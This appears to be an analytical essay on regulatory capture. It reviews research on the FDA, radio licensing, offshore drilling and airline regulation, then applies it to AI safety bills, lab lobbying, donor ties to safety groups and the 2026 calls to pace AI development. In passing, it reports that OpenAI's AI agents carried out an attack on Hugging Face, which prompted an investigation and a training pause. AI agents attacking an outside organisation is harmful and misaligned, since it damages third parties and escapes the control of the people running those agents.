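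Carpenter found another advantage for companies that are first to treat a disease. He assumed that patients stop pressing the regulator once they have a drug that works for them. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them, approving it helps 50,000 people. A second drug that also cures half of all patients would help only 25,000 of those who remain. A drug that cured 60 percent would still help only 30,000, so the regulator would have less reason to hurry with it than with the first drug, even though it is better. Large companies benefit from this if they tend to enter new markets first, and there is some evidence that they do. They can also survive a long review more easily than a startup, which may fail if its only product is delayed.

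The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that companies do not choose which products to submit, that each drug treats only one disease, and that the regulator never loses knowledge, although real agencies do when experienced staff leave. It also does not show that drug companies have no improper influence over the FDA. When Carpenter added political influence to the model, the advantage of entering a market early grew. He concludes that a researcher would see faster approvals for large companies with or without capture.

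The two explanations make some different predictions. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink or disappear when researchers compare companies that have submitted the same number of products. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients have organized, not on how well producers have. Stigler's principle gives researchers no reason to run these tests, because it treats the advantage itself as enough to show capture.

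Something similar could happen if a government approved AI models before release. Examiners who had tested six models from one lab would know its methods, and might reasonably take longer over the first model from an unfamiliar company. Accelerationists could then be right that approval rules favor the leading labs, even if they were wrong that the labs had captured the regulators. Supporters of approval rules would still need to address this advantage, and replacing corrupt officials would not remove it.

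Companies' expertise can have a comparable effect. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on industries so complex that regulators must get much of their information from the companies they oversee. Policy in such industries may favor the companies even when officials want only to serve the public. McCarty argues that such policy can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

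### Objections to the strict standard

Companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public, so a standard that requires evidence of intent will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this, but reply that people diagnose capture far too often and that scholars should meet a higher standard than journalists do. Their answer works well for someone writing a history of an agency, but is less helpful to a legislator who has to decide now whether a new regulator needs protection from industry influence. They acknowledge that practical decisions will almost always rest on inconclusive evidence. A failure to prove capture also doesn't show that an agency is independent, since the companies that hide their influence best would leave the least evidence.

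Cultural capture makes this problem worse. Kwak thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it determined a decision, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. Kwak (2013) recalls in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the hard part of writing about it was telling it apart from ordinary ideology. An official who favors free markets may have absorbed this view from bankers or may have held it since college. Carpenter and Moss still count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to bring it about. Kwak replies, in effect, that influence can matter without meeting their definition, and that a government which guards only against bribery will remain open to other kinds of influence.

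People also disagree about what the public interest is. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, Citibank's federal regulator proposed a rule that treated late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. This looks very much like corrosive capture, but Kwak notes a plausible defense, that banks may be able to offer cheaper credit if they don't have to follow fifty sets of fee rules. He also warns against judging the period's deregulation only by the financial crisis that followed, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

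Carpenter and Moss answer that nobody can be certain about the common good, but people can state and defend their view of it so that others can try to refute it. This shows where people disagree, though it doesn't settle the disagreement. In the case of AI, they often disagree about *B*. Someone who thinks the danger is serious might put a safety law's benefits at 100 and its costs at 40, and would give up on the law only if capture added more than 60 to the costs. Someone who thinks the danger is mostly imaginary might put the benefits at 30 against the same costs, and would reject the law even if no company had ever lobbied for it. Proof of capture should change people's minds only if they think the law's benefits exceed its other costs, but by less than the cost of capture.

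## How often capture has been found

In 2006 the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the research on regulatory capture and called the evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". Posner had made a similar complaint in 1974. Moss and Carpenter wrote in 2014 that Dal Bó's remark was still broadly correct, though becoming less so. Scarce evidence could mean that capture is uncommon or that few people have looked for it properly. Moss and Carpenter's edited volume was an attempt to look for it properly, and it provides much of the case for thinking that capture is rarer than Stigler predicted.

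### What the volume concludes

The volume's main conclusions have different kinds of support, and the editors are fairly open about this.

| Conclusion | Its standing |
|---|---|
| People often diagnose capture on weak evidence | An argument that several of the case studies support |
| Weak capture may be widespread | A hypothesis that the editors already held and that the chapters partly support |
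| Credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture is hard to find | A finding about earlier research and the volume's own cases |
| Strong and pervasive capture are both quite rare | The editors' suspicion |
| Industries now press for looser rules more often than for more regulation | The editors' judgment, which they qualify with "probably" |

Strong capture has been hard to find, but it may not be rare. When companies can hide their influence, it is doubtful that researchers would usually have found strong capture where it existed.

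The last conclusion depends on a change in the kind of agency governments create. Many older agencies each supervised a single industry and controlled its prices and entry. Newer ones more often regulate an issue, such as pollution, across the whole economy. A company has less hope of using such an agency against its competitors, and more reason to resist the costs it imposes. This is plausible, but the editors did not count lobbying campaigns of each kind. The conclusion also covers only what companies try to do, not whether they succeed. It should still trouble accelerationists, because their argument is about entry barriers.

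### The radio decision of 1927

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. A wider band would have fit more stations. Some economists, especially Thomas Hazlett, therefore treated the decision as a classic case of capture, in which existing broadcasters kept out competitors.

*Capturing History* (Moss and Decker, 2014) checked this story against the historical record. Hazlett had relied heavily on one source, *Radio Broadcast*, according to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the volume. Moss and Decker found that many other groups had opposed a wider band. Engineers worried about interference, manufacturers worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters who had supposedly captured the commission were divided, and some were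 the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero".

I think of nothing in the volume that refutes a specific accusation more thoroughly.

But agreement among the groups of the day does not prove that the decision was good for the public, because people who might later have founded or listened to new stations were not there to object. Hazlett's broader argument, according to the Hoover Institution, is that the Commerce Department had already worked out how to recognize stations' property rights, so the usual story of chaos before the commission is wrong. If he is right, the commission may have been unnecessary, but that would not show that it was captured.

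*Capturing History* also warns against circular reasoning. A historian who uses Stigler's theory to infer that broadcasters were behind the decision cannot then cite the decision as evidence for the theory.

### Oil rigs and coal mines

The Minerals Management Service looks much worse. Its roughly 1,600 employees leased federal offshore property to oil companies, collected the money due from them and regulated their drilling. Carrigan (2014) writes in *Captured by Disaster?* that the agency is, at first glance, perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. Agency employees and people from the industry were involved in bribery, excessive gift-giving, drug use and sexual misconduct. The Deepwater Horizon disaster, which began in April 2010, released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

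The agency's rules also came partly from the industry. According to SEJ's *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, the agency completed a regulation on dangerous undersea pressures two weeks after the blowout. It took the wording from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, as it had for dozens of earlier rules. The agency had received two favorable comments on the regulation, one from another industry group and one from BP, whose well had blown out.

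Carrigan nevertheless doubts that capture explains the agency's priorities. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan describes a long shift in political and public opinion toward producing oil and gas and away from safety and the environment, which the spill interrupted only temporarily. Legislators had also given the agency goals that could conflict. On Carrigan's account, the agency was doing what the public and its political superiors wanted when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to development.

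This explains the agency's enthusiasm for drilling better than it explains the borrowed rules, since a voter can want more oil and still expect the government to check the industry's safety standards itself. However, the Petroleum Institute's engineers may have known the most about undersea pressure, and copied wording does not show that the rule was bad. The case for some capture here remains fairly strong, but nobody has shown how much of the disaster capture caused.

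Many people instead blamed the agency's mix of functions. According to The Regulatory Review, Carrigan found that federal agencies that combine regulation with other functions perform worse on average. But he doubted that this made the spill predictable, or that splitting up the agency would do much to prevent another.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration enforces safety rules in coal mines more aggressively after a well-publicized disaster, then relaxes. Critics say the industry controls the agency except when the public is watching. Gordon and Hafer (2014), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, propose that the agency also responds to its political superiors, whose goals change when an election replaces them or an accident alarms the public. Their statistical analysis found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence.

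Wallach notes that many observers may find this distinction too fine, but the two explanations call for different remedies. Making officials more independent might cure capture, but changing a lenient policy that voters chose would require different voters or at least a different government. The distinction is less clear if mining companies helped elect that government, because some of the industry's influence would then reach the agency through political appointees. A study that treated the two explanations as separate could understate that influence.

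### Drugs and complex industries

Carpenter's chapter on the FDA distinguishes entry-barrier capture from corrosive capture. According to Wallach, Carpenter provides evidence that the older idea of a regulator protecting established companies does not fit the agency. But he is more sympathetic to the claim that the FDA's reliance on fees from drug companies has let the industry influence ideas about how to regulate drugs, leading to hurried and lax reviews. Whether a researcher finds capture at an agency can therefore depend on which kind they look for.

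In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter called the FDA's regulation of medical devices an example of weak capture and described strong capture as policy that an industry effectively writes and carries out. The volume's definition instead depends on whether the public would be better off without the rule. The Minerals Management Service's borrowed rules could be strong capture by the essay's definition but weak capture by the volume's, if they still made drilling safer than having no rules. The claim that strong capture is rare is therefore ambiguous without a definition.

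McCarty's mathematical model shows what could happen under certain assumptions but does not measure how often it does. In a later version, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017), a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a company that understands the effects of different policies much better than the agency does. The agency can learn only by monitoring the company's efforts to regulate itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the company wants.

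A tougher agency does not necessarily solve this problem. If its aims differ from the company's, the company invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose a policy the company dislikes. To use invented numbers, a friendly agency might obtain enough information to produce a public benefit of 60 but give up 20 of it by favoring the company, leaving the public with 40. If a hostile agency makes no such concession but learns only enough to produce 25, the public does better with the friendly one. If the subject were simpler, the hostile agency might learn enough by itself to produce 50, and the public would do better with it instead.

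Wallach criticizes two assumptions in McCarty's chapter for the volume: that enough spending will reveal a regulation's true effects, and that companies fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second is especially doubtful for AI. The labs know more about their models than officials do, but the models still behave in ways the labs don't expect, so an agency that deferred to the labs might adopt their mistakes as well as their preferences.

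### Why airline regulation comes closest

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out for decades, is the closest the editors come to a proven case. The first two parts of their standard are unusually easy to apply here, because the public had an obvious interest in cheap and efficient air travel and the board directly controlled both fares and entry. The Richmond Fed explains that the board based the profits it allowed on the costs airlines reported, which gave airlines a reason to overinvest and run up costs.

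Deregulation in 1978 also gave researchers a rare chance to see the same industry without the rules. According to Wallach, the consensus is that opening up commercial air travel benefited the public. For most safety rules, nobody finds out what would have happened without them.

According to Carpenter and Moss, proof that the airlines' own efforts shaped the board's policy "remains elusive". They also warn that the board's abolition makes it easy to assume it was strongly captured. The airlines certainly had a motive, but the accusations at the 1975 Senate hearings do not document what the airlines did.

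Under the board's policies, profitable routes also paid for unprofitable ones, and the board argued that small cities would otherwise lose their air service. Those cities had their own reasons to defend the system, regardless of what the large airlines wanted.

The way the system ended is also hard to reconcile with complete capture. Wallach cites *The Politics of Deregulation*, a 1985 book by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in which the leaders of the criticized commissions came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves. Congress followed, and the industries resisted surprisingly little. An agency that the airlines fully controlled would hardly have started to dismantle their protection, though it may still have served them faithfully for most of its existence.

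### What studies of influence measure

Most statistical studies address a narrower question than the case studies do, such as whether an agency's decision moves toward what a company requested. Researchers have found such influence quite often. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2019) lists several channels for it, including contacts with regulators, the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, and the threat of a court challenge.

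Comments on proposed rules are the easiest channel to study, because agencies publish them. Susan Webb Yackee's chapter in the volume examines rules that the Department of Transportation made between 2002 and 2005. She infers capture where an industry participated persistently and disproportionately in rulemaking, had consistent influence, and seemed to work against other political actors. She also found that state and local officials who commented could counter business influence. Wallach objects that she gives no account of the public interest, and that her data cannot distinguish illegitimate influence from businesses "winning arguments legitimately". For example, a company that pointed out a real mistake in a draft rule would look influential by her measure.

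Bertrand and colleagues' 2021 study of corporate gifts and federal comments is much larger but has a similar limit. The effect it found would move an agency's typical explanation of a rule from the 50th percentile to about the 56th in resemblance to the donor company's comment, assuming resemblance follows a bell curve. That is a modest change in wording, and the study does not show whether it harmed the public.

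The revolving door is harder to interpret. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior position at Comcast, which the commission regulated, about a year after casting pivotal votes in several decisions that favored the industry. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in such cases but far from proven. A better test would compare officials who later joined the industry with colleagues who decided similar cases and stayed. Even then, it is unclear what result to expect, because an official who hopes for a job may go easy on a future employer or may enforce the rules aggressively to demonstrate a skill that companies will pay for.

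Campaign money can influence regulators even when it isn't exchanged for favors. Gordon and Hafer argued in a 2005 article that companies' political spending can act as a signal to agencies, and Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella have modeled capture by threat. A regulator may want to serve the public but back down because a company has shown that it can retaliate. In that case, a study that looked only for favors in return for donations would miss some of the influence. Moss and Carpenter think that unspoken exchanges, through either donations or jobs, are almost certainly more typical in the United States than illegal payments, but they do not estimate how common such exchanges are.

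*The Regulation of Entry* (2002), a well-known study by Simeon Djankov and three other economists, compared the rules for starting a business in many countries. It found no visible social benefits from strict rules, and concluded that the main beneficiaries seemed to be politicians and bureaucrats. Carpenter and Moss complain that the study considered only good regulation and captured regulation, and ignored everything between them. The study's conclusion also differs from Stigler's, because officials who enrich themselves are not acting on behalf of the established industry.

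Other research finds limits to what industries can obtain. David Moss and Mary Oey studied three major cases in which poorly organized interests defeated better organized ones. In each, Congress acted after alarming press coverage. In 1980, for example, it created the Superfund program to clean up toxic waste, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national coverage of the contamination at Love Canal. Alexander Dyck, Moss and Luigi Zingales found that lawmakers in the Progressive Era were more likely to depart from their normal voting patterns on an issue after investigative journalism about it. Large, unorganized groups are therefore at a disadvantage, as Olson argued, but they can still prevail over industry.

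### Why the cases do not give a rate

A set of chosen cases can show that strong capture is not inevitable, but not what share of agencies are strongly captured. One contents list for Carpenter and Moss's volume titles the case-study section "Misdiagnosing Capture and Case Studies of Regulatory Success", though the published heading is "Regulatory Case Studies". Editors who look for misdiagnoses and successes will find some, just as an earlier generation looked for capture and found it. Most of the agencies studied are American, so the results may not apply to countries with weaker courts or a less independent press.

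The standard of proof also affects how often capture is found. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, another review, says the editors' definition sets a high bar for establishing capture. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would set a much lower one. He would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts health, safety and environmental policies proposed by the companies it regulates, because this suggests the agency is not taking enough precautions. By that standard, the Minerals Management Service would probably have counted as captured long before the spill.

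Let *p* be the true share of captured agencies, *s* the share of those that a test detects, and *f* the share of other agencies that it wrongly accuses. The share that researchers report as captured is then

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose that 20 of 100 agencies are captured. A strict test that detects a quarter of them and has no false positives would find 5. A loose test that detects all 20 but also wrongly flags 30 percent of the other 80 would find 44. Honest researchers could therefore report either figure for the same agencies. To work back to the true figure, they would need to know how often their test detects real capture and how often it flags agencies that aren't captured, and nobody knows these rates. Carpenter wrote in his ProMarket essay that society has not settled on the measurements or warning signs needed to identify capture.

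Wallach's main criticism is that the volume applies its skepticism unevenly. It harshly criticizes old claims that capture produced too much regulation, but welcomes new ideas, such as cultural capture, that explain why there is too little. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's chapter presents the FDA's attempts to regulate tobacco as a victory over the industry, and doubts that Philip Morris's preferred outcome involved FDA regulation. But Philip Morris lobbied aggressively for such regulation in the 2000s, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted protection from new competitors.

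The example is a good one, and the volume should have taken it more seriously. But Wallach's explanation rests on a plausible motive, which the editors rightly consider inadequate evidence. Demonstrating capture would require company records, or a provision that Philip Morris obtained and that kept rivals out.

Wallach also thinks an accusation of capture lets people question their opponents' good faith while appearing scientific. Economists once used such accusations to argue for deregulation, and he suspects the editors want to use them to argue for more regulation. He may be right, but this does not weaken Moss and Decker's evidence about radio, which he praises. He also points out that the deregulation of airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls turned out well, although some of the research behind it was poor. Correcting a weak diagnosis of capture therefore does not by itself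 settle whether a rule should stay.

### What carries over to a new industry

This research supports a rough expectation that industry is likely to have some influence on a new regulator, but not a percentage that could be applied to AI. A claim that this influence makes the regulation worse than having no regulation needs separate evidence.

An AI regulator might be more prone to capture than an established American agency. *Beyond regulatory capture* notes that in complex industries such as oil, civil aviation and nuclear power, the knowledge needed for regulation often exists only inside the industry. Cuéllar found that public health agencies that had built up their own scientific expertise were more independent of the companies they regulated than the federal firearms bureau was of gun dealers. A new agency with a small staff has not had time to build such expertise, so it would probably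 have to rely on the labs to explain their own AI models. McCarty's model predicts the greatest tilt toward industry in that situation.

Heavy press coverage of AI should make capture less likely, at least while it lasts. But the mine safety evidence suggests that regulators can become less vigilant when public attention fades, and many decisions about testing standards will be too technical to interest the public.

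The type of agency also matters. The editors' belief that industries now seldom seek entry barriers depends partly on the decline of agencies that supervise a single industry. An agency that dealt only with AI and could block the release of new models would reverse that change. It would somewhat resemble the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose record would then be a more relevant warning than that of an agency like the Environmental Protection Agency. A law that requires labs to publish safety plans and report incidents gives officials no comparable power to keep a company out, so the airline case is much less relevant to it.

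## Who backed and who opposed AI safety bills

Andreessen's account implies that frontier labs and safety advocates want the same laws, while startups and their investors oppose them. State bills since 2024 have provided a fair test of this, because companies and campaigners had to take positions on them before anyone knew the outcome. The best known are California's SB 1047 and SB 53, both by State Senator Scott Wiener, and New York's RAISE Act.

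SB 1047 was the most demanding of the three bills. It would have required developers of the costliest models to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor, and test whether their models could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Developers could also have been liable for a catastrophe. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

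### Positions on three bills

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for major changes, then gave lukewarm approval | Endorsed it | Criticized an early version, welcomed the final law |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European agreements instead | Welcomed the final law |
| Google | Objected by letter | No clear public stand of its own | No clear public stand of its own |
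| Meta | Objected by letter | Mildly favorable | No clear public stand of its own |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Critical of state rules on AI development | A partner publicly attacked it |
| Main safety groups | Cosponsored it | Cosponsored it | Supported it |
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it | Became law in September 2025 | Became law in December 2025, after amendments |

Three of the four labs objected to SB 1047, and the fourth asked legislators to weaken it. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. OpenAI also listed three federal bills it supported, which it said would back a government testing institute, widen access to research resources and improve AI education. From that description, none seems to impose duties on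 OpenAI comparable to those in SB 1047. A company can favor regulation in general and still oppose whichever bill is close to passing, so its letters about specific bills are better evidence of its position than its speeches.

Meta's main complaint was about open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the company's objection to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they feared being held responsible for everything other people did with them. More than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator also signed a letter against the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, was unusual among technology executives in supporting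 it.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter (2024) applies the capture argument to this bill. The firm, which then had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance and that the costs would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". But the firm also wrote that the bill had met pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem".

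These two claims are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's story about bootleggers. If the bill would have benefited big technology companies, most of them acted against their own interests. The firm could still have been right about costs, since a rule can hurt every company and hurt small ones most. The large companies may have expected to lose more from liability than they would gain from having fewer competitors, but in that case the bill had few bootleggers behind it.

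SB 53 required much less. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that the bill would "establish a level playing field" by turning the leading labs' existing voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic endorsed it, preferring disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* also lists Meta among the companies that were more supportive this time. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticized the legislature's version of the RAISE Act as too broad, but Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law after Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that brought it closer to California's.

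OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law of 2026 even though it requires a yearly outside audit. Only two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed state regulation of frontier models. The two labs' support for the Illinois law is some evidence against the view that labs support safety laws only when those laws require almost nothing.

### The changes Anthropic asked for

SB 1047 is also the best evidence on whether a lab shaped the details of a safety bill. In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core". Under its proposal, companies would have to write and publish safety plans, tell the truth about them, and share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe, but the state would not decide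 what the plans contained.

The committee passed an amended bill on August 15. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom six days later, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. The table shows what happened to Anthropic's main requests.

| Anthropic's request | Effect on the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Looser | Adopted, but another agency received some of its powers |
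| Restrict lawsuits by the state before any harm occurs | Looser | Partly adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties such as perjury | Looser | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Looser | Not adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing | Looser | Not adopted |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Looser | Not adopted |
| Let the quality of a safety plan affect liability after a catastrophe | Tighter | Adopted |
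| Publish safety plans instead of filing them with the state | Mixed | Largely adopted |

Most of these changes loosened the bill. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* also describes the amendments as Wiener's response to various parties, including Anthropic. Anthropic therefore did influence the details, as accelerationists suspect, but it is less clear how much it achieved alone, because other companies wanted some of the same changes.

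This influence is hard to reconcile with the accelerationist argument. In Stigler's theory, an industry that wants protection from newcomers should welcome an agency with power over the market, at least if it expects to control that agency, but Anthropic asked California not to create one. It argued that the agency would have wide discretion and no experience building frontier models, and that it might harm startups and independent developers as well as the labs. Anthropic also wanted the bill to cover a modified version of another company's model only if the modification cost at least $10 million, which would have spared most small companies. Legislators adopted a similar limit.

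If this was capture, it looks more like the corrosive kind. But under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need to show that the deleted provisions would have served the public. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It called safety plans "wet clay" and said that its leaders had spent months drafting its own plan, yet applying it to a product launch had still exposed many ambiguities. A regulator that set the details in 2024 might well have chosen the wrong ones, but Anthropic also had an obvious interest in saying so because it would have had to follow them.

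Two of Anthropic's requests deserve more suspicion than the rest. One was to delete a section of the original SB 1047 on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, on the grounds that it was irrelevant to catastrophic risk. The section was odd in a safety bill, but uniform prices might have stopped cloud companies from offering favored labs better terms than startups. Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing, were major investors in Anthropic. Deleting the section could therefore have protected a commercial advantage, though Anthropic wrote in its letter only that the section might have unintended effects on the market.

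The other is the bill's core requirement that companies write safety plans. Anthropic had published the industry's first such plan and told legislators that it had found the burden reasonable. Yandle warned that a company gains when the law requires others to adopt what it already uses. Anthropic's gain would probably have been small, because OpenAI and Google had similar plans and the bill would have let each company write its own. The burden would have been greater for the companies that Anthropic said had no plan or only a vague one.

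Anthropic finally concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition on the same day. A coalition of business groups also remained opposed, complaining in a letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024) that the amendments failed to address most of the bill's central problems. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

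### Who pays for the safety groups

Labs and safety groups can support the same bill without working together, so critics of the safety movement have looked for financial links between them. The movement's largest donor has money tied to a frontier lab.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna formed Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal rights and AI safety. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. He served as a nonvoting observer on its board, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so they would not profit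 from it personally.

There are personal ties too. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Nolan writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

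Bass (2026), a critic of the company, alleged on X in September that this money had created a "regulatory capture machine". By his account, the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds most of its portfolio in Anthropic stock, worth more than $7.7 billion. He wrote that the foundation supports the groups that warn about AI, as well as METR, which evaluates AI models and which Amodei had proposed as an outside evaluator. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

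That conclusion does not follow even if all his figures are correct, because a grant from a shareholder is not a payment from the company. But he does identify a real conflict of interest. A foundation with $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock would gain $77 million to give away if a safety law raised the company's value by 1 percent, and would lose $770 million if the law slowed the company down and cut its value by 10 percent. Moving the shares to a nonprofit prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from getting richer, but the nonprofit still has more to spend when the shares rise.

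This incentive would make groups that depend on the money more likely to support laws that help Anthropic in particular and less likely to campaign to stop its work. They should therefore treat Anthropic more gently than other groups do. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically, but a study could compare what groups said about Anthropic before and after they received grants, much as Bertrand and colleagues did with corporate gifts and comments on federal rules. One counterexample is the Center for AI Safety, which received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 and has since become one of Anthropic's most prominent critics.

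Other donors have similar connections. The LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* names three early investors in Anthropic who also gave money to AI safety. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that Anthropic would have raised as much without them, although "aligned" investors might have helped it recruit staff. So the safety movement's reputation may have helped Anthropic as a business, whatever effect it had on any bill.

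None of these accounts describes a lab paying a safety group to support a law. But safety groups are likely to receive much more money from the labs' success soon. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's public offering price, and the company matches employees' gifts of stock with shares of its own. Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as global poverty.

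This will probably affect independent researchers too. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The funder's chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. A safety group could take that money and remain honest, but outsiders would find its independence harder to verify.

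### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has had its own suspicions about who was behind the safety groups. In 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. They included the Midas Project, a watchdog, and Encode, a youth-led group formerly called Encode Justice that had cosponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them, and it asked for communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for communications about SB 53.

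Jason Kwon, the executive who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, said the groups' opposition raised questions about their funding and possible coordination. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Like the accelerationists, Kwon suspected a hidden bootlegger, but his suspect was a rival of OpenAI who aimed to obstruct the company rather than regulate the industry.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his side of the lawsuit. The request about SB 53 is harder to explain, since the bill had nothing to do with the restructuring. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that many nonprofit leaders would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. Whatever OpenAI intended, companies do not usually treat coalition partners this way.

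### The letters and statements of 2026

The labs came closest to a shared position in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Employees of competing labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", for which Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

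The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI also backed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

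In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the call, according to Axios. That month, Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The word "lawful" matters because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

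A skeptic could reasonably see all this as a cartel asking for permission. Stigler thought that industries turn to the state for things they cannot do alone, including jointly limiting production. Several facts fit this reading less well. The letter asked for tools rather than limits, its signers were employees, and a slowdown at the frontier would give weaker competitors time to catch up. The timing also suggests that fear was a motive. Altman said that the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it had already led OpenAI to pause training at its own expense.

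Even then, the labs disagreed on some issues. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed a separate letter defending open models. Anthropic responded that it had never advocated banning open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on distillation. This disagreement is a better place than the pacing letter to look for a rule that would give Anthropic a particular advantage.

Relations between Anthropic and the safety movement were getting worse. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, signers of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, they accused it of racing to build self-improving AI, weakening its safety pledges and having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signers a rare coalition.

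The signers were a mixed group. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, mentions Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos. They signed alongside the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, three groups that want much tighter limits on AI. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who in July had welcomed the employees' agreement on pacing, also signed, so he could support a proposal that the labs backed while distrusting one of those labs.

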